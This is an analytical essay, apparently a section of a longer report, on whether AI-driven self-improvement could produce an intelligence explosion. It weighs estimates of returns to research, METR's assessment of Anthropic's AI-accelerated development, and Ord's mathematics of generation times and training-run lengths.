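| Stockfish, a chess program, 2013–2024 | Computation for a given playing strength | Tests of new versions per day | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Computation for training | Authors of papers | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Data for training | Authors of papers | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
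| Solvers for logic problems, 1997–2018 | Computing time | Authors of papers | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Computing time | Authors of papers | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

Each range in brackets contains 90% of the probability. The US estimate is Erdil and colleagues' own, and its error is based on the assumption that more research does not slow progress.

Stockfish has by far the best data. Its developers publish daily counts of their tests, and Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the program's strength. Their central estimate of 0.83 is below the threshold, but the margin of error includes values above it. Dividing the annual growth rate of efficiency (55%) by that of tests (23%) would have given 2.4, which is above the threshold and almost three times the central estimate. This is a good reason to distrust such rough calculations in fields with worse data. Test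 counts are an awkward proxy even here, because they reflect how many experiments the developers ran more than how much thinking went into them. Causation could also run both ways, if volunteers do more testing when the program seems to be improving.

The other four software estimates rest on very little data. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over the whole period and a count of authors. They began with a deliberately vague assumption, a central value of 1 with a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it using that average rate. For logic solvers, they had to infer the rate itself. One study had concluded that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware, so they assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two years, like the hardware.

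A count of authors gives a student's minor paper the same weight as a major discovery. The count also depends on how the field is defined. In a young field, the number of specialists may grow far faster than the number of all people whose work was relevant. Faster growth in measured effort lowers the estimated returns, so the definition alone could determine whether the estimate is above or below 1.

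Recent figures from AI companies don't settle the matter either. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, from 1.5-fold for training small models to tenfold for all the methods that go into a model. They also cite estimates that the staff of leading laboratories grows two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips 3.3-fold. If total research effort grew between twofold and 3.3-fold, dividing the growth rates gives returns from about 0.3 to 3.3.

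### Eth and Davidson's case for an explosion

Eth and Davidson use evidence of this sort to argue that software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. Training a frontier model takes far more computation than running one copy, so the chips that trained it can then run a large workforce of copies. In early 2025 they put this workforce at probably hundreds of thousands, and they expected many millions within a few years. They estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and they suggest that with so much extra labour it might double every month or two.

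If an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies of it would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this but argue that efficiency gains would soon reduce the thinking time needed.

Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research. They give most weight to the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, because modern AI uses the same basic methods. This estimate concerns the cost of training a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running one. In response, they cite an OpenAI finding that the costs of training and running image recognition models fell at nearly the same rate, halving every 16 and 15 months respectively.

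Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of the returns for two reasons. Developers improve finished models with better tools and further training, which measurements of basic training efficiency leave out, and new models can do things that no number of old ones could. They think either factor could double the returns, and their best guess is about 1 to 4. These adjustments are the weakest part of the calculation, since no data show how large they should be. Past software progress also happened while the supply of chips was growing quickly, so they lower their guess to about 0.5 to 2 if the supply is held fixed.

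That final range has 1 in the middle. Suppose again that the first doubling takes four months and no effort is duplicated. A thousandfold improvement then takes 13 months if returns are 2 and about 340 years if they are 0.5. Duplicated effort brings these times much closer together, because it makes extra AI researchers matter less. If λ is 0.4, the same range of returns gives about two to 16 years. So the evidence is inconclusive about whether the loop would accelerate, but in many of the cases where it doesn't, software would still improve a thousandfold within a fraction of a lifetime.

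### Two philosophers on diminishing returns

David Chalmers's argument in *The Singularity* depends on the premise that gains in intelligence bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers and therefore 10% better at design, it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Chalmers considers the objection that each gain in intelligence might lead to a smaller one, and answers that small differences in ability can have large effects. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who was not that much more intelligent than the average person but could design a computer, which the average person could not do.

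The Turing example compares people who face the same problem, whereas each machine in Chalmers's series faces a harder problem than the one before. In Jones's equation, a machine can be a proportionally better researcher and still make slower progress if β is large enough. The premise also sets no limit on how long each generation takes. The machines could keep improving by 10% a generation even if each generation took twice as long as the last. The best reply on Chalmers's behalf is that a weaker premise would be enough. In the accelerating case above, doubling the AI workforce raises the speed of research by only about half, and each idea is harder to find than the last, yet growth still speeds up because λ is slightly greater than β.

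David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that there is no good reason to expect AI research to escape diminishing returns, the usual pattern in which further progress takes ever more effort. Anyone who predicts an explosion has to show that growth would accelerate, and keep accelerating, despite this pattern.

He is right about the usual pattern, but it shows only that β is greater than zero. Computer hardware is the clearest example. Improving it has taken ever more research effort, yet Eth and Davidson cite estimates by Davidson that the returns were about 7 historically and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. At returns of 5, 20 doublings of performance need four doublings of research effort, or 16 times as much. Those returns are five times the threshold, even though a critic could cite the 16-fold increase as proof that ideas were running out. Eth and Davidson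 warn that the estimates are probably somewhat too high, because they credit research with gains that came from experience and larger factories.

Thorstad's demand for *sustained* acceleration is harder to meet. Eth and Davidson accept that returns to research must eventually fall to zero, since there is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, but they doubt that this limit lies just above human level. The largest models of early 2025 took close to 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, about 100 times Cotra's unadjusted estimate of the operations a human brain performs while growing up. That gap suggests room for six or seven more doublings of training efficiency before machines learn with as little computation as people do, provided they can make up for the brain's head start from evolution.

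But even a short acceleration can matter. Suppose that the accelerating case runs for ten doublings and then β rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so that growth begins to slow. By then a doubling takes only two months. The next ten doublings take about 28 months, and software becomes a million times as efficient in just under five years, with most of the gain coming after the acceleration has ended. Thorstad's objection would be correct in the long run, but software would still have improved enormously within a few years. The objection is stronger if returns are below the threshold from the start. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that today's loop, with humans still doing much of the research, is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

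## How strong is the self-improvement loop today?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that today's loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration. They estimated the three numbers whose product must exceed 1 for it to do so: the returns to research, how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, or standard tests. One point is a small step, equal to the gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, both models from the AI company Anthropic.

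### What one more point has to be worth

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips have all grown roughly threefold a year. They get the third number by comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), so a doubling adds about 4.5 points, and a single point takes about 17% more effective compute.

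They have almost no evidence for the middle number, so they work out how large it would have to be:

1 × (response of research to capability) × 6.5 > 1

The response must exceed 1/6.5, a continuously compounded rate of about 15% per ECI point, so one more point has to make research about 17% more productive. Suppose better algorithms raise efficiency by 17%, which gains one point. If that point makes research 17% more productive, the laboratory can eventually gain another 17% in efficiency and another point. If it makes research only 9% more productive, the next gain is about half as large, the one after that about a quarter, and the loop fades.

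To estimate what a point has been worth recently, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, its programming agent. The two models are 16 points apart. At the start of the period, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers any faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that gives

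4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09

or about 9% per point. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration needs.

### Why 9% could be wrong in both directions

The fourfold gain is the median of 130 employees' estimates, made in March 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one used for the 16 points. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, and cites research showing that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. That research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In METR's randomised trial of 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer over tasks when allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, but it is a good reason not to rely on the staff's estimates alone. Labour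 is also only one input to research, and an engineer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run.

A broader survey by METR (2026) gave lower numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their gains, which they estimated at 1.4-fold to twofold. It asked separately about speed and the value of the work, since someone can do more work without producing more value. Not all the respondents were building frontier models, so the table below uses their answers only to show how much the result depends on the size of the gain.

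| Research productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Strength of the loop (threshold = 1) | Eventual pace of progress, compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| Twofold | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| Twelvefold | 1.0 | No upper limit |

The last column adds up each outside gain and the further gains it produces through the loop. At a strength of 0.5, an outside gain produces further gains of half its size, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, so the total is twice the original gain. A loop well below the threshold can therefore still double the pace of progress, as long as staff and chips keep growing as before, but it can't make progress speed up indefinitely.

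The 9% figure may understate the future value of a point. It is an average over a period that began when models were too weak to help much with research, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to rise. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold.

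The other two numbers could also change the conclusion. Eth and Davidson put returns to research with a fixed supply of chips between 0.5 and 2. At 2, a point would need to add only about 8% to research productivity, so the loop would already pass at 9%. At 0.5, it would need to add about 31%. The figure of 6.5 depends on treating a better algorithm as interchangeable with more chips, but some algorithms give their full benefit only in very large training runs.

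Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the missing number, which doesn't rely on asking staff how productive they feel. Older data on the trade-off between training a better model and running it for longer imply that one ECI point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the point's effect on all research. At 30%, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget this way to reach the threshold, while at 15% even the whole budget would fall just short. No company publishes the share, but it is rising. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less.

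### Naam's wider gap

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects it to do so autonomously at some point. But he thinks each more capable model gives a smaller speed-up than the one before, and each further advance takes far more computation and money. He doubts that full automation would set off an explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough, because these diminishing returns would remain.

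If we keep Cunningham and colleagues' other two numbers, a loop five to ten times too weak corresponds to a productivity gain of only 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold over the 16 points, which is close to the lower answers in METR's survey. Much of the difference between Naam's conclusion and Cunningham and colleagues' could therefore come from how much one believes Anthropic's staff.

Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI's internal records, which group research tasks by how long a person would need for them. OpenAI's models completed tasks of less than 15 minutes without human intervention 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Models did much better on benchmarks. Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on METR programming tasks of about three hours. Naam estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6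 Sol would reach the same success rate on tasks of about four hours, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that task length doubles with every five ECI points. That is 16 times as long as on OpenAI's real research tasks.

He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are different. A larger problem is that these records measure autonomy, while the strength of the loop depends on productivity. If an AI does four hours of work and a researcher spends ten minutes correcting it, the AI has failed the autonomy test but saved almost four hours. The flat average may also hide progress, because people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust a tool. The records are good evidence that OpenAI could not soon dismiss its researchers, but much weaker evidence about how much faster those researchers now work.

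In an October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam considers whether running many agents could make up for the weak self-improvement loop. He finds that many agents working in parallel get through a long list of problems faster, but their advantage on harder problems shrinks very quickly as their number grows. If he is right, estimates that count a million copies as a million researchers are far too high. He admits that he has few experiments to rely on.

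Other economists share some of his doubts. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found AI progress speeding up, but at a rising cost per unit of progress, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. For the opposing view, the post quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics because in both fields a machine can check the answers and practise thousands of times. He credits this for models going from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. Patel's argument is a reason to expect the value of an ECI point to rise, though testing an idea in AI research, unlike checking a proof, often requires an expensive experiment.

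### What the laboratories count

Claude wrote more than four-fifths of Anthropic's code in May 2026, up from "low single-digits" before the launch of Claude Code, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though the company calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Line counts are a poor measure of productivity because a model can write 200 lines where a careful programmer would write 50. Anthropic also judged Claude's code to be somewhat worse than its staff's as recently as late 2025.

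Anthropic has since introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning does with only high-level supervision. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that this share rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the research tasks, but the index recorded none that it completed with full autonomy. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Slightly lenient rating wouldn't explain a rise from 1% to 26%, but an outsider can't tell whether the tasks Claude leads are the ones that determine the pace of research.

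OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. This claim also rests on the company's own measurements. The claim is compatible with the 15-minute figure, because people can step in while the "intern" works.

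Neither company's figures are a good measure of judgement, such as choosing which experiment to run next. Anthropic has compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. They also report that, in the companies' published tests, the models optimised a program better than people who had 8 to 40 hours to do it, but usually failed at complicated debugging.

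Whole research projects are a harder test. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research. The weaknesses it identifies include poor execution and poor taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Four attempts are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that better judgement alone would not make AI an independent researcher.

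### Heavy use and a steady trend

Public models' scores on the ECI have grown quickly but fairly steadily, without the sharp acceleration one might expect if AI does so much of the work. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is no more than we would expect from the growth in inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and a four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Together these multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 each year, which at 6.5 points per factor of *e* implies a gain of 16 to 18 points.

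AI can do most of the programming and still speed up research only a little. Suppose programming takes up 30% of a researcher's time and AI does four-fifths of it without supervision. The researcher saves 24% of the time and works about 1.3 times as fast. The remaining 76% takes as long as before, and includes the rest of the programming, reading results, arguing about what to try and waiting for experiments.

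Even a large gain in research speed may not show up as faster progress, because ideas are getting harder to find. If research effort has to triple every year just to keep progress steady, a one-off doubling of productivity is worth about seven and a half months of ordinary growth in staff and chips. A company that hired more slowly over that time would see no acceleration. AI could therefore be contributing even if the ECI is only rising steadily, since progress might have slowed without it.

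Faster progress doesn't prove that AI is responsible. Epoch AI found that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, but that change came almost a year before Claude Code was released. When Mythos Preview scored unusually well in spring 2026, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the score was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

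### METR looks inside Anthropic

Anthropic, which had more information than the public trend provides, reported in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR read a confidential version of the report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

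The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

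The estimate relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. After October 2025, AECI scores grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR explains the 1.4 figure by suggesting that Anthropic's older scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

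The acceleration is hard to see in public because much of it comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the old trend. Anthropic's own estimate was about 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and rose to 1.9, matching METR's, once it included its newest internal models. At least for Anthropic, this weakens Naam's argument from the absence of any acceleration.

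METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out one other explanation because, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, training compute had not been growing any faster than before. At the growth rates above, algorithms account for only about two-fifths of the normal rise in the ECI, and training compute for the rest. So if total progress nearly doubled while compute grew at its old rate, progress in algorithms and data must have roughly tripled.

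The productivity gains that staff claimed had grown even faster than the measured pace. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. This figure can't be compared with the twelvefold gain that would have put the loop at its threshold over Cunningham and colleagues' 16 points, because the newer models are presumably further along the index than Opus 4.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's. In interviews, staff said that research still advanced mainly through people using AI as an assistant.

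The doubling itself calls for caution. AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may have been slower, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Readers also can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help competitors go faster. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Ajeya Cotra, who devised the biological anchors and now works at METR, went further, saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy (quoted by Mowshowitz).

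A doubled pace is compatible with a loop strength below 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If AI caused all of the speed-up and the pace had settled, a factor of two would imply a loop strength of 0.5, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would imply strengths from about 0.2 to 0.7. But Anthropic's pace may well not have settled, and if it is still rising, the loop is stronger than these figures suggest. One year of faster scores is too short a record to show whether the loop is levelling off or approaching 1.

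## How long does one round of self-improvement take?

A self-improvement loop can be strong but slow. If each new AI model doubled the pace of research but took two years to build, an intelligence explosion could not happen in six months. The equations for the software loop leave out this delay. In them, each gain in efficiency reaches the AI workforce at once, but in practice a company often has to train a new model before its AI researchers get better.

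Ord calls the time one trip around the loop takes the *generation time*, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in very short steps. People often don't hear the steps, and a smooth curve describes the rise well enough. An AI company's steps can last months or years, in which case a smooth curve can be badly wrong.

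### Why growth in steps can't reach infinity

Suppose a machine's capability *A* starts at 1 and rises by *A*<sup>2</sup> in each six-month round. It goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, which it reaches after two and a half years. After three years it is about 11 trillion. If capability grew continuously by the same rule, d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>2</sup> with time counted in rounds, it would reach infinity after six months, when the stepwise version has only doubled. In steps, capability is finite on every date, because only finitely many rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount.

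Infinity becomes possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter. Let *T*<sub>n</sub> be the length of the *n*th round and Δ*A*<sub>n</sub> the capability that it adds. Ord's theorem is that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

Σ *T*<sub>n</sub> is finite, and Σ Δ*A*<sub>n</sub> = ∞

Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, which he calls the Zeno condition, and their gains must add up to more than any finite number, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

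If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds are over by any given date, so capability is still finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability stays finite even after infinitely many rounds. If the rounds take a finite total time and the gains add up to infinity, all the rounds are over by some date, and capability has passed every finite level by then.

Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough. If each round lasts a year divided by its number (12 months, six, four, three and so on), about 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, but the total time grows without limit. If each round lasts a year divided by the square of its number (12 months, three, one and a third and so on), infinitely many fit into 20 months.

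Huge gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. In Ord's example, a process whose rounds shrink as 1/*n* never reaches infinite capability, even if every round multiplies capability by a huge factor, 2<sup>*A*</sup>, but one whose rounds shrink as 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> does, even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n*. This is a mathematical curiosity, though. If the first round took a month, the second process would reach infinite capability after about 101 months, but by month 50 each round would have to be shorter than the time light takes to cross a proton. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can make real rounds arbitrarily short.

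Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on how much each round adds:

doubling time = *T*<sub>n</sub> / log<sub>2</sub>(*A*<sub>n</sub> / *A*<sub>n−1</sub>)

In the example with six-month rounds, the doubling time falls from six months in the first round to 17 days in the fifth, while the generation time stays at six months. A shrinking doubling time therefore shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it will reach infinity at a definite date. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months. If this pattern continued, the measure would still be finite at every date, although someone used to the standard equations might expect it to become infinite at a definite one.

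Some measures could reach infinity without anything strange happening. For example, a machine's average time between failures becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. Ord points out that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that a model can complete, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would show perfect reliability on one kind of task but would do little to shorten the next round of self-improvement.

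### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The idea that self-improvement could speed up by shortening its own rounds is about 40 years old. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined artificial researchers helping to make computers cheaper. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. His equations reached infinity about four and a half, 11 or 21 years after a chosen starting point, depending on how much money went into new machines. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, but he thought the computer science community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

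Ord retells this in a simpler form. Computing speed doubles in two years. AI now does the research, so faster computers make the researchers faster, and the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. In years, the total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

and computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

Now suppose no round can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, or 45 months in total. After that, every doubling takes three months, so growth settles at four doublings, or 16-fold, a year. The remaining 75 months of the decade allow 25 more doublings, for a total of 29 in ten years. The table shows how much the result depends on the minimum length of a round.

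| Shortest possible round | Doublings in ten years | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Unlimited | Infinite at year 4 |
| 1 month | 78 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 3 months | 29 | About 540 million |
| 6 months | 16 | About 66,000 |
| 1 year | 9 | 512 |
| 2 years (rounds never shorten) | 5 | 32 |

A minimum time for each round keeps growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth would still transform the world within a decade unless something else limited it. Some other limit would very likely take effect long before a 540-million-fold gain. Ord sketches an explosion in which growth climbs from a human-speed exponential to a machine-speed one as the rounds get shorter, stays at that rate for a while, and then levels off at some ceiling.

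The assumption that each round doubles capability is generous. If rounds took a year and each added 20%, a thousandfold gain would take 38 years. If each added only 5%, it would take about 142 years, longer than a human lifetime. The length of a round alone can therefore rule out an explosion that lasts weeks, but ruling out one that lasts decades also requires the gain per round to be small.

Ord is still concerned about self-improvement. He notes that even running the old trend ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress each year. But he told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he doesn't dismiss the possibility.

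### From decades to seconds

Rounds of self-improvement vary widely in length. Ord estimates that the slowest take decades, such as developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method chipmakers use to print the finest circuits. Designing a better way to pretrain models takes months. Changing a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives a model tools, instructions and memory, can take seconds. Reinforcement learning falls in between. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, an online post about the limits of current methods, allows weeks to months for AI to create new practice tasks and train the next model on them.

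Slower loops of self-improvement may not keep up with the fastest one. An agent that rewrites its scaffold a thousand times a day still has the same model inside it, and Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly. The time that matters is the whole delay between finding an improvement and getting faster research from it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a separate symbol for this delay, alongside the strength of the feedback and the rate at which further improvements get harder to find.

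Pretraining is the best-documented loop. According to Epoch AI, training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Tom Davidson put a typical frontier run at about three months in early 2025, so the same trend would give about five months by the autumn of 2026. An intelligence explosion would need runs to get shorter, but they have been getting longer because companies have been training bigger models.

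Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, and the limit is close. If a company must finish a model by a fixed date, starting later loses computing time but lets it use better chips and algorithms. If these together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the best length for the run is 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the chips available for a given price improve 1.35-fold. That makes *g* equal to ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 a year, so the longest run worth doing takes about 8.6 months. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around 2027.

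The formula implies that if algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, any run longer than about six weeks would be a waste, because a run that started later would overtake it. Faster progress during an intelligence explosion would therefore push companies towards shorter rounds.

However, companies don't really choose the length of their runs this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a 2023 test of the same model, found that the chips in its sample of training runs were on average two and a half years out of date. Researchers consulted for the paper said they couldn't predict progress well enough to plan around it. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which is consistent with Epoch AI's limit but also with many other explanations.

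Release dates can make rounds look much shorter than they are. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models has o1-mini in September 2024, o1 in December, Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025 and o3 in the middle of April. But Google made Gemini and OpenAI made the others, and a company can release a better model by giving an existing one more reinforcement learning. Projects can also overlap. If a laboratory starts a three-month run every month, it gets a new model every month, but a discovery made today still can't improve its AI researchers for at least three months. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, which would be far more informative than release dates.

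### Why more chips don't simply make a run shorter

Each adjustment in a training run starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so the adjustments have to happen in sequence. Adding chips can make each adjustment faster, but the chips then have to exchange results more often.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* contains a formula from which we can work out the shortest possible run. A model with *N* adjustable numbers trains on about 20*N* tokens, or fragments of text. With *B* tokens in each batch, that takes 20*N*/*B* adjustments. If the work is spread across many chips, each adjustment needs about four exchanges of data for every layer of the network, so

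shortest run = (20*N* / *B*) × 4 × layers × time per exchange

If a model has 120 layers, trains on batches of four million tokens, and needs nine microseconds per exchange, one adjustment takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers needs five million adjustments, so training it takes at least six hours. Training a model with 400 trillion takes at least about 100 days, however many chips the company owns.

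Today's runs take months, far longer than six hours, so this kind of delay isn't what makes them long. Finishing a 100-day run in six hours would require at least 400 times as many chips. The chips would also work less efficiently, because when a task is split too finely, they spend more time moving data than calculating. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that, with the technology of the time, this inefficiency would become a serious problem for three-month runs of more than 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations.

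Larger batches mean fewer adjustments, but beyond a certain size they bring diminishing returns. If batches can grow as fast as one study suggests, the efficiency problem starts at runs about 100 times larger. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) gives an extreme example of what happens when larger batches no longer help. It projects that training a model repeatedly on a limited stock of text would take about 340 million adjustments at 2.1 seconds each. A large laboratory could obtain the 6,144 chips required, but the run would take 22.6 years. More chips could shorten it, though larger batches might produce a worse model.

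Reinforcement learning is harder to shorten. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) compares reading with writing in a model with 96 layers. During pretraining, the model processes 32,768 tokens of existing text in parallel, which takes 96 steps. Writing the same number of tokens takes 3,145,728 steps because the model has to produce them one after another. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write out its attempt before a checker can score it. If each token takes a hundredth of a second, one attempt of this length takes five and a half minutes, and a thousand rounds of attempt and adjustment take almost four days. If each attempt is a five-hour programming project, a thousand rounds take about seven months. Developers can overlap some of this work by training on attempts from a slightly older version of the model, but they still have to wait longer for results when tasks are longer.

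### Does retraining prevent an explosion?

A research note by Davidson, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), concludes that it doesn't. He asks how many times software must double in efficiency before the *pace* of software progress doubles. His rough estimate is five. (In the accelerating case worked through earlier, where each doubling takes 93.3% as long as the last, the number is ten.)

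To double its pace of progress with retraining, a laboratory also has to halve the length of its training runs, or they will hold up everything else. It can do this by using one doubling of software efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computation, in half the time, instead of a better model with the same computation. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is bigger in extreme scenarios. If one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the laboratory now needs two.

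Forethought's spreadsheet model gives longer delays. It starts when AI fully automates AI research, with software progress about ten times as fast as in early 2025, and measures the time until capability becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, starting from 30-day runs | With retraining, starting from 100-day runs |
|---|---|---|---|
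| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The two calculations differ because the 20% figure assumes automation arrives gradually, so companies have already shortened their runs by the time progress is ten times as fast. In the spreadsheet, full automation arrives while runs are still long. The 30-day column seems a better guide than the 100-day one if companies see automation coming, because when efficiency doubles every month, a run of more than six weeks achieves less than a shorter one started later.

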